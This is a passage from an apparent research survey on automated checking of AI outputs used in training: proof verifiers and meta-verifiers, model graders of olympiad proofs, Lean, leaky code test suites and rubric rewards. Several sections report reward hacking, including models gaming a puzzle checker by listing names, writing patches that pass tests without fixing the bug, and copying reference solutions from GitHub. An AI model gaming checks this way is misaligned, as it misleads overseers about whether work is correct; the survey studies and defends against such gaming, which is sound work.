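A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving the right score for the wrong reason. For example, if a proof deserves 0 because its induction step fails, the verifier can give it 0 for an imaginary mistake in the algebra. Its list of problems is then useless to anyone who wants to repair the proof.

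To close the loophole, mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier on their grades. The meta-verifier does not have to find errors in the proof. It checks whether the errors that the verifier reported exist and whether they justify the score. Its own score, $R_{\text{meta}}$, then became another factor in the verifier's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

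where $R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$. An invented error now costs the verifier its reward even when the overall score is correct. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier itself measured that rise, so part of it may reflect the verifier learning what this particular judge likes.

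The verifier then supplied the reward for a proof generator, which had to write a proof and an honest assessment of it. With $R_Y$ as the verifier's score for the proof, the generator's reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_Z$ rewards a self-assessment that agrees with the verifier's score and reports real problems. If the generator writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect, it earns nothing. If it writes the same proof and correctly explains why it fails, it earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

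As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new labelled proofs to keep up. DeepSeek automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof $n$ times independently.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes $m$ checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm the problem.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets 1. In all other cases DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to a mathematician.

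In the last two rounds of training this procedure replaced human labelling altogether.

For the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of candidate proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on DeepSeek's own verifier.

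### Decomposed oversight inside mathematics

DeepSeek avoided learned judges for the reasoning tasks in DeepSeek-R1, but it returned to one when it moved from answers to proofs, because no program could supply the reward. The new judge is also a decomposed overseer. The labelling procedure collects many reports of possible faults, examines each one separately and combines the findings by a fixed rule, instead of relying on one verdict on the whole proof.

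The method divides the checking by reported fault, and each run of the verifier still reads the whole proof. This division resembles debate, and both methods depend on it being easier to confirm a reported error than to find an unreported one. Shao and colleagues observed this while helping people label proofs, and they add that models also learn to check reports from fewer examples.

The meta-verifier removes false reports of errors but cannot find an error that every analysis missed, so a proof with such an error gets the label 1. Running more analyses helps only if each has some chance of finding the error. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of catching a flaw, at least one of 64 will catch it about 96% of the time. If the flaw rests on a misconception that the verifier learned in training, all 64 will miss it. Bowkis and colleagues raised this problem of shared errors about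 research, though in mathematics an expert can at least settle the matter by reading the proof closely.

### How reliably models grade proofs

DeepSeek's verifier had special training for its task. General-purpose models grade proofs less well than their skill at solving problems would suggest.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts grade the 48 resulting proofs from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. With ordinary prompting and voting, every model they compared stayed below 0.70, even when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the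 best model reached 0.53. A grader of new mathematics would have to work without them, since open problems have no reference solutions.

Average agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs by a weaker model on two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither a majority vote over five judgements nor a reference solution fixed this. Correct proofs of hard problems are rare, so even an error rate of about 15% can leave most accepted proofs wrong. For example, if 20 of 1,000 candidate proofs are correct and a judge accepts all of those along with 15% of the rest, it accepts 167 proofs, of which 147 are wrong.

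Mahdavi and colleagues also suspect that judges respond to style. On one existing test set, they predicted that a proof was right only if it contained a line of three hyphens and the problem didn't contain the word "triangle". This rule was correct 65% of the time and beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Models often fail at geometry, and some of the strongest separate sections with hyphens. When the researchers trained a judge with reinforcement learning, it got better at grading proofs but no better at recognising solutions with wrong final answers, which suggests that it had mainly learned what a rigorous proof looks like. The possibility that judges respond to style somewhat weakens the evidence from Wen and colleagues, because RLVR may also have changed the style of the solutions that their model judge compared.

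One remedy is to have a model divide each proof into steps, judge them one at a time, and accept the proof only if every step passes. When Mahdavi and colleagues tried this, the accepted proofs were more often correct, but the method rejected so many correct proofs that its overall accuracy fell well below that of judging the whole proof. Under this rule, even if the judge wrongly rejects only 3% of correct steps, a correct proof of 20 steps has just a 54% chance of passing.

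*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a prompt that demands strict step-by-step checking. The prompt made models reject correct proofs, possibly because they overlooked how a later part of the argument resolves an apparent gap. Averaged across the paper's prompts, six models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on correct and on flawed proofs) between 76.6% and 87.7%. The smaller models scored lower mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the bad argument and approved it, or supplied a missing argument without saying so and gave the proof credit for it.

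A different decomposition worked better. Naik and colleagues used an AI agent to write 12 prompts that each tell the model to look for errors in a different way. One makes use of the habit of silent repair by telling the model to fix the proof, then reject it if the fix was more than trivial. With all 12 prompts, one model identified 137 of 140 known errors, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. Because such prompts also lead models to reject many correct proofs, the researchers built a second set for actual grading. They run a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accept a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable. This raised the balanced accuracy of small models by up to 9.1 percentage points, bringing some level with much larger models.

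Ospanov and colleagues had some success dividing the judgement another way. A model makes a case for each grade from 0 to 7, and a judge then examines these cases repeatedly, giving more attention to the promising and the uncertain ones. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, agreement with experts was 0.63, up from 0.45 with majority voting, but it hardly changed for another model that was already at 0.64. The method needs a reference solution, so it cannot yet help with new results.

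In these experiments, decomposition helped when the parts were different questions about the whole proof and the rule for combining verdicts tolerated some mistakes. It did harm when the parts were isolated steps and one mistaken verdict could get the proof rejected.

### What step checking costs

Even where step checking works, it is worth using only if it does better than simpler uses of the same computing power. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that rewrites a model's solution as a chain of small steps, each with a stated justification. Model judges check the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or declines to give one. The tests covered two sets of mathematics problems and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

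| Benchmark | Right answers before checking | Share of attempts certified | Right answers among those certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| MATH (first 100 problems of a test set) | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

On the two harder sets, a certified answer was far more likely to be right, but the system certified few answers. On the easy set, it did not certify 13% of attempts, and accuracy among the certified answers was less than two points higher.

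On GPQA, the whole process produced about 8.5 times as much text as a single solution. For a similar amount of output, Gupta and colleagues could sample eight solutions and keep an answer only when enough of them agreed. This kept 35% of the questions, the same share as step checking, and 82.9% of those answers were right. The two methods differed in accuracy by 4.8 points, with an uncertainty interval of −8.2 to +18.5, so the experiment does not show that step checking is better than a vote at picking out right answers.

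Unlike a vote, step checking also produces a chain of reasoning that someone can inspect. But when Gupta and colleagues had outside models audit the certified GPQA chains without the answer key, the acceptance rate was only 61% to 68%, depending on how the researchers combined the audits. One model audited all 105 chains and a second completed 57. The first model rejected the argument in 25 cases where the answer was right. No person settled these disagreements, and some rejections may have come from missing context. Still, the audit gives no support for treating a certificate from small model judges as proof that the reasoning is valid.

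Many of the system's refusals also came from failures to turn free-form solutions into checkable parts, rather than from bad reasoning. In one diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems ended before any judge evaluated them because a model failed to rewrite the solution in the required form.

### Formal proof checkers

Lean, a widely used proof checker, avoids the unreliability of model judges by checking that every inference follows from the axioms, definitions or results already proved.

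A proof checker is an extreme form of decomposed overseer. It divides a proof into single inferences, the smallest possible parts, and checking each one requires no understanding of the whole. It rejects a proof if any inference is bad, which is the same strict rule that failed for model judges. The rule works here because the verdict on each inference is exact, barring a bug in the checker. Errors therefore do not accumulate, and a proof with a million inferences is as secure as one with ten. The proof's security also does not depend on how an AI system found it or whether anyone trusts that system.

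Software has entirely replaced the human judge of the 2018 proposals in checking whether formal proofs are valid. Translating informal mathematics into formal statements still requires human judgement.

A checker confirms that a statement follows from its definitions, but the statement or the definitions may not match what the author meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. An author who meant integers but used natural numbers by mistake could give a valid proof that $a - b$ is never negative, which is false for integers.

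### Whether the theorem is the one announced

AI-produced mathematics gave this problem practical importance in 2026. That autumn, OpenAI produced a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. It gave the proof to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, which decided to check it before making it public. In their 3 November update, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal account.

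That work showed that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its result was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, Douglas and colleagues reported in their statement of 25 November. Lean had correctly accepted a proof of something slightly different. The committee had to formulate stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues concluded that for a problem like this one, the computer settles whether the proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

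The episode suggests that machine-checking proofs leaves people much less to check, but that what remains requires expertise. The experts did not have to verify each inference in the proof, but someone who does not know the subject could not have seen that the statement was too weak. A program cannot compare a formal definition with an intention that exists only in textbooks and in physicists' minds. Decomposition can also help here, since a reviewer can examine the definitions one at a time and test whether the constructed object has the properties it should have, though an expert has to decide which properties are enough.

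OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, raised a similar issue. The proof can be valid even if the public believes it establishes a different theorem. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explained that the theorem concerns a fluid under a smooth external force, whose flow develops a point at which the equations stop having a smooth solution. Lean's acceptance of the proof has no bearing on whether this can happen without an external force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published paper and Lean files narrowed the result in ways that the original announcement had not.

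### Understanding and credit

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true and what else its proof makes possible. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Better proof checking cannot answer this objection, since it applies even to a flawless proof of exactly the right statement.

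Some evidence suggests that proofs can be correct without being easy to understand. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) took different models' solutions to 382 competition problems, kept only those that had passed a correctness check, and compared how concise they were, how much tedious calculation they contained and how easy they were to follow, among other qualities. Most of these qualities were only weakly related to a model's accuracy. Solutions by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. Prompts could change each quality of an individual proof, but this often moderately reduced correctness.

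Petrov and colleagues do not offer these measures as a definition of a good proof. Experts may want a shorter argument than students do, and some of the measures rely on a model judge. Competition problems are also far from research, where it may take years to see that an idea is useful. Explanation is therefore a fuzzy task in mathematics, even when correctness is settled.

A proof checker also doesn't check where a proof's ideas came from. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which its Yang–Mills construction rests. Lean checks borrowed and original lemmas in the same way, so people who knew the literature were needed to notice the omission.

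## What do automatic tests miss in code?

A test suite runs a program on only a few chosen inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every case its theorem describes. Tests therefore accept some wrong code. They also reject some correct code, and they rarely measure whether code is readable, well documented or easy to maintain. A model trained on tests with gaps can learn to exploit those gaps habitually, although results differ on how readily this happens. Researchers have measured the effects of several remedies, but mostly on small models, artificial tasks or finished code.

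### What project maintainers reject

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a real problem and the project's code from before the fix. The model must write a patch (a set of edits) that passes the tests for the original human fix. In a real project, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the code) would also have to accept the patch.

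In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, compared automatic tests with the judgment of project maintainers. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

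METR made this adjustment because maintainers also reject good human work. When METR gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had once accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After the adjustment, scores based on maintainers' decisions averaged 24 percentage points below scores based on tests, compared with 35 points before it.

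The maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests for three main reasons. Some did not fix the problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

METR does not take these rejections as evidence of a fundamental limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems. The five models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the maintainers had instructions to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet.

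In METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches in full and found none that a project could merge as it stood.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
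| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Four passing patches are a very small sample, but apart from errors in the core function, the faults were about as common in them as in the patches that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time the original maintainers had spent on a task.

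A program can check formatting, but whether documentation is clear or code will be easy to maintain is a fuzzy question. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches, which suggests there is a lot of room for disagreement.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) audited 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

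METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only one task in 27. OpenAI's results may differ partly because it looked at tasks that models failed repeatedly, where faulty tests are more likely to turn up.

OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests required implementation details that weren't in the instructions. In other tasks, the instructions left out whole requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour.

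The audit also found tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. Experienced engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review by AI agents under human supervision. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Training data has similar faults. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents, which are models that use software tools to work on a project. Whenever a test looked too strict, a model wrote an alternative fix that followed the instructions, and the audit counted an error only if the tests rejected that fix. It found such errors in 1,091 tasks (48%).

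Tests that accept wrong code are more dangerous in training than tests that reject correct code, because they reward the model for its mistakes. Rejecting correct code still wastes good attempts and may push the model to guess hidden details.

### How false positives add up

As with judges of proofs, many accepted attempts can be wrong when correct ones are rare, even if the false-positive rate is low. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. If 20 of 100 attempts are correct, it accepts those 20 and 4 of the other 80, so about 17% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If only 10 of 1,000 are correct, it accepts those 10 and about 50 of the other 990, so about 83% of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

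If $p$ is the share of attempts that are correct and $f$ is the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of rewarded attempts that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2% to bring the share of passing solutions that are wrong back down to 17% on the harder task, so tests need to be most accurate on the tasks a model can barely solve. GRPO makes this worse because it gives a rare false positive the same large advantage as a rare success.

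Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many wrong fixes were in public training data. SWE-smith's dataset contains 5,016 recorded attempts that developers kept because the patches passed the tests. Rajan took 873 attempts whose patches differed from the reference fix and ran both the patch and the reference fix on further inputs. In 19.4% of cases, the two behaved differently on an input that the task described. More than half of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results, but a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. That figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how the verdicts of two model reviewers are combined.

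The same method gave 5.4% for a second dataset and 2.3% for a third. One rewarded patch set a cookie for every subdomain of a website, despite an option meant to prevent that. No person checked the reviewers' verdicts, and more extensive testing might have found more errors.

Rajan also asked models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. These figures include every patch that behaved differently from the reference fix, and some of those may be valid alternatives. The figures fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if they include only patches that behaved differently on inputs described in the task. Both models could see the tests and part of the reference fix, which a model in training normally could not. The comparison still suggests that a test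 suite's false-positive rate depends on which model writes the code, so tests that are adequate for one model may be too weak for its successor.

### Whether training exploits the gaps

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that training can teach a model to exploit a checker. They used logic puzzles instead of ordinary programming tasks. The model sees descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to write a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker only tests whether the rule gives those trains the right labels, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, much as a program can pass its tests by storing the expected results.

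To detect this, the researchers used isomorphic perturbation testing. They gave every train and car a new name but left its colour and other properties unchanged. A real rule still works after the renaming, while a list of the old names fails. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the check with the new names.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took 368. GPT-5 mini took none at its lowest reasoning effort setting and more than 80 at its highest. Models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR took none. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open OLMo models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts.

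Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renamed version. In the first run, the rewards from the two checkers separated at around step 250, and the gap grew to about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found much less harm from the ordinary gaps in a widely used test suite. Zhang preregistered the study, committing to the main hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, repeating each training run five times. The first version earned rewards from the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and the second from a separate set of about 105 per task.

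Training with weak tests made the model look better than it was but barely changed what it could do. After 400 steps, the version with the weak tests had earned 8.37 points more reward in training than the other version. On new tasks, it did 0.20 points worse, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts that passed the weak tests and failed the larger set. About 48% were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as errors in the larger set. The share of rewarded attempts that were false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let existing errors through but did not teach the model to exploit the tests. Experiments with two other small models also found no large loss of ability.

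Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors, including these two. They conclude that the damage depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can learn to trigger its errors. In one experiment they describe, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final mathematics score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

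This helps reconcile the two results. Listing the trains by name works on every puzzle, so a model that discovers the trick can keep using it. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were mostly honest mistakes specific to one task, so they gave the model no general trick to learn.

It is less clear what would happen with larger models and longer training. One warning sign is that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 took no shortcuts, while OLMo 3.1, which had the same training but a longer RLVR stage, took 13.

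### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out the conditions under which a model earns more reward while giving fewer correct answers. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ now stand for the share of answers it accepts, and let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The reward depends only on $p$, but the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. As training changes $p$ and $q$ over time $t$, correctness falls whenever

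$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the rate at which correct answers are lost as a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the rate at which they are gained as the checker accepts more answers. For example, suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 40%. The reward goes up by 10 points, but the share of answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 40% to 36%.

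Two effects determine whether the share of wrong answers among those that pass the tests grows. First, training reinforces these accepted errors in proportion to how common they are. Second, learning from correct answers also changes how likely accepted errors are. If the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones favour accepted errors even more, the wrong share tends to grow. If those changes make accepted errors less likely, they can outweigh the first effect and the wrong share shrinks.

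Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record alone cannot reveal whether the checker has accepted wrong answers. The checker can give the same verdicts whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, and training then produces the same record of answers, rewards and model updates. No monitor that relies only on this record can distinguish the two cases, and no adjustment based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. A person reading the outputs might well notice a mistake, but only by using knowledge of the task that the checker lacks and an overseer can supply.

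### Repairing the tests

The most direct remedy is to write better tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) revised the benchmark that OpenAI had criticised, using an automated audit that flagged 387 of its 731 tasks for engineers to fix. It also cut off network access while a model worked, because a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub, a site that hosts code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. The model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks once GitHub was blocked.

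According to Rajan, the developers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks. Even after that, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could pass the tests with a wrong patch on 23 of the 100 tasks Rajan sampled.

Models can easily write extra tests, but those tests need checking too. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the model-written tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. Asking another model whether the new tests worked was unreliable. In one run, a model judge reported that seven of eight flawed tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

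The results were much better when every new test had to accept the reference fix and reject the known wrong one. With that rule, Rajan got working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data. These tests catch errors that someone has already found, but other errors may still get through.

A small audit before training can show which test suites most need repair. Zhang sampled 16 attempts per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted well which tasks would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match in order). Gupta and Joshi note that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these false positives. In Zhang's experiment, stronger tests mainly made the reward more accurate and did little to improve the model's ability.

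### Fuzzing the checker

Fuzzing means running a program on many unusual inputs to find bugs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to checkers before training began. Ray used a program to generate wrong answers that a checker might accept, then compared the verdicts of a faulty checker with those of a stricter one.

For simple programming tasks, the faulty checker accepted 55.7% of the wrong answers on average, while the stricter one accepted none. In a step-by-step comparison on 100 wrong answers, the faulty checker accepted 55. That number fell to 26 when the checker stopped counting printed text as a result, and to zero when Ray added hidden tests.

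Stricter checkers can fail to read more of the responses. In a trial with existing mathematics checkers, the one with no false positives could read only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for a more permissive one. Ray wrote the faulty checkers deliberately and did not train a language model, so the results show that fuzzing can find known kinds of bug, but not that it leads to better models.

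### Auditing a sample

If a developer cannot tell from the training record whether the checker accepted wrong answers, they can check some of the accepted answers independently. Moya and colleagues tested this with a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

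The researchers then revealed the true verdict on a random quarter of the accepted answers. They changed the training to make the errors they found less likely, while aiming to keep acceptance rising at the same rate. Correctness reached 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer.

This is a large effect, but the task had one obvious trick and the audits were always right. Gupta and Joshi describe a less encouraging result from the arithmetic experiments with planted triggers such as "python". In the worst cases, using a trusted checker on every tenth training step did not prevent collapse. Preventing it required using the checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

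An auditor of real software also has to recognise faults that the tests missed. METR's maintainers could do this, but they have little time, which is one reason to look for ways to divide up a code review.

### Criteria for each repository

A decomposed overseer can review a patch against criteria written for that task and repository (the project's full collection of code). In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a model explore the repository and write a rubric before seeing any patches. The criteria covered which files a patch should change, whether it met the request, whether it left existing tests and unrelated code alone, and how the code should behave when run.

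A model judge then marked each criterion as met or not met, without running the code. The score is the weighted share of criteria met. If a patch meets criteria with weights of 3 and 2 but fails one with a weight of 1, it scores 5/6, or about 0.83.

The researchers tested whether these scores could pick a working patch from 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. For each of the two models that wrote patches, the table shows the share of tasks on which the chosen patch passed the benchmark's tests.

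| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by a model | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| One overall verdict on each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Repository-specific rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric beat a single overall verdict by about four points. Decomposition may not explain the whole gain, because the model that wrote the rubric had explored the repository, while the judge giving the overall verdict saw only the task and the patch.

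Rubrics can also catch problems that tests miss, though they raise many false alarms. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed criteria useful, most often because a patch had missed a problem's root cause or an unusual case. It judged the other 46% unhelpful, for example because they required one particular fix.

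*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 7,291 patches from 15 systems. Given one patch that passed a task's tests and one that failed, the rubric ranked the passing patch higher about 83% of the time. Writing a rubric typically cost 25 cents, and judging a patch cost half a cent. Some disagreements between the rubric and the tests came from tests that did not match the task. Others came from mistakes in the criteria or the judging, or from faults that stopped the code from running, which the judge missed when reading the code. A rubric is therefore a poor replacement for tests where they are available, but it can add to them.

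Both groups validated their rubrics mainly against test results, and neither compared the scores with maintainers' decisions, so it is unclear how many of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected a rubric would catch. Both also used rubrics to judge finished patches and did not train the models that wrote them. Their results therefore do not show whether a model rewarded for meeting the criteria would learn to exploit them, as some models have done with tests.

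## Can checklists stand in for a missing checker?

Checklists can only partly substitute for a missing checker. They give a model something to learn from on tasks where no program can check whether an answer is good, and splitting the judgement into separate items averages out some of a model judge's random mistakes. Splitting doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes consistently, or catch faults the checklist leaves out. Models tend to learn to exploit both weaknesses during training, so their scores can keep rising after their answers have stopped improving.

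### How a rubric becomes a reward

Researchers have tried rubric rewards more widely on open-ended tasks than any other form of decomposed oversight. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys their use in medical consultation, legal judgment, research planning, emotional support and image generation. Usually a language model writes a rubric for each prompt, a model judge scores the answer against it, and the weighted score becomes the reward in training.

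Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Desirable features have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights, so an answer earns credit for having the first and avoiding the second.

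Suppose a pregnant woman asks why a blood test shows that her haemoglobin is low. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. It gives 2 for advising her to see a healthcare provider and 1 for plain language. Medically false statements have a weight of −4, and an answer earns 4 points if it contains none. An answer that gives the explanation and the advice in heavy jargon, without saying anything false, scores (5 + 2 + 0 + 4)/12, or about 0.92. If it also says that low haemoglobin never needs treatment in pregnancy, which is false, it scores 7/12, or about 0.58. Without the criterion about false statements, both versions would score 7/8, or about 0.88.

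### Why splitting a judgement can reduce noise

If a model judge gives many separate verdicts on an answer instead of one verdict on the whole, its mistakes may partly cancel. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, develop this argument for a method they call Soft-RLVR, in which the reward is the share of checklist items that a model judge marks as met.

Take a checklist of ten equally weighted criteria and a judge that gets each verdict wrong 20% of the time. One answer truly meets 90% of the criteria and another meets 60%. Their expected scores are

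$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

Each verdict has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the errors are independent, the average of ten verdicts has a standard deviation of √(0.16/10), or about 0.13, and the better answer scores higher about 84% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. With forty verdicts, the standard deviation falls to about 0.06, and the better answer scores higher about 98% of the time.

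Dash and colleagues prove that the average of any $K$ independent yes-or-no verdicts has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$. The bound holds because the variance of each verdict is at most 1/4.

A checklist gives partial credit to responses that fail. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel", a response that uses the word but meets the other two requirements has failed, yet it earns 2/3. Dash and colleagues therefore show only that a checklist gives a better training signal when two conditions hold. On responses that meet every requirement, the judge must recognise a met item at least as reliably as it recognises a fully correct response. On responses that fail, the reduction in noise must outweigh the undeserved credit.

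They tested the idea on instructions whose requirements a program can check, but did not use that program in training. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, and either GPT-OSS-20B or the larger GPT-OSS-120B, both open models from OpenAI, judged the responses of a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions. Its score before training was 73.9%.

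| Reward | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 80.8% | 85.6% |
| Share of checklist items met | 84.2% | 85.0% |

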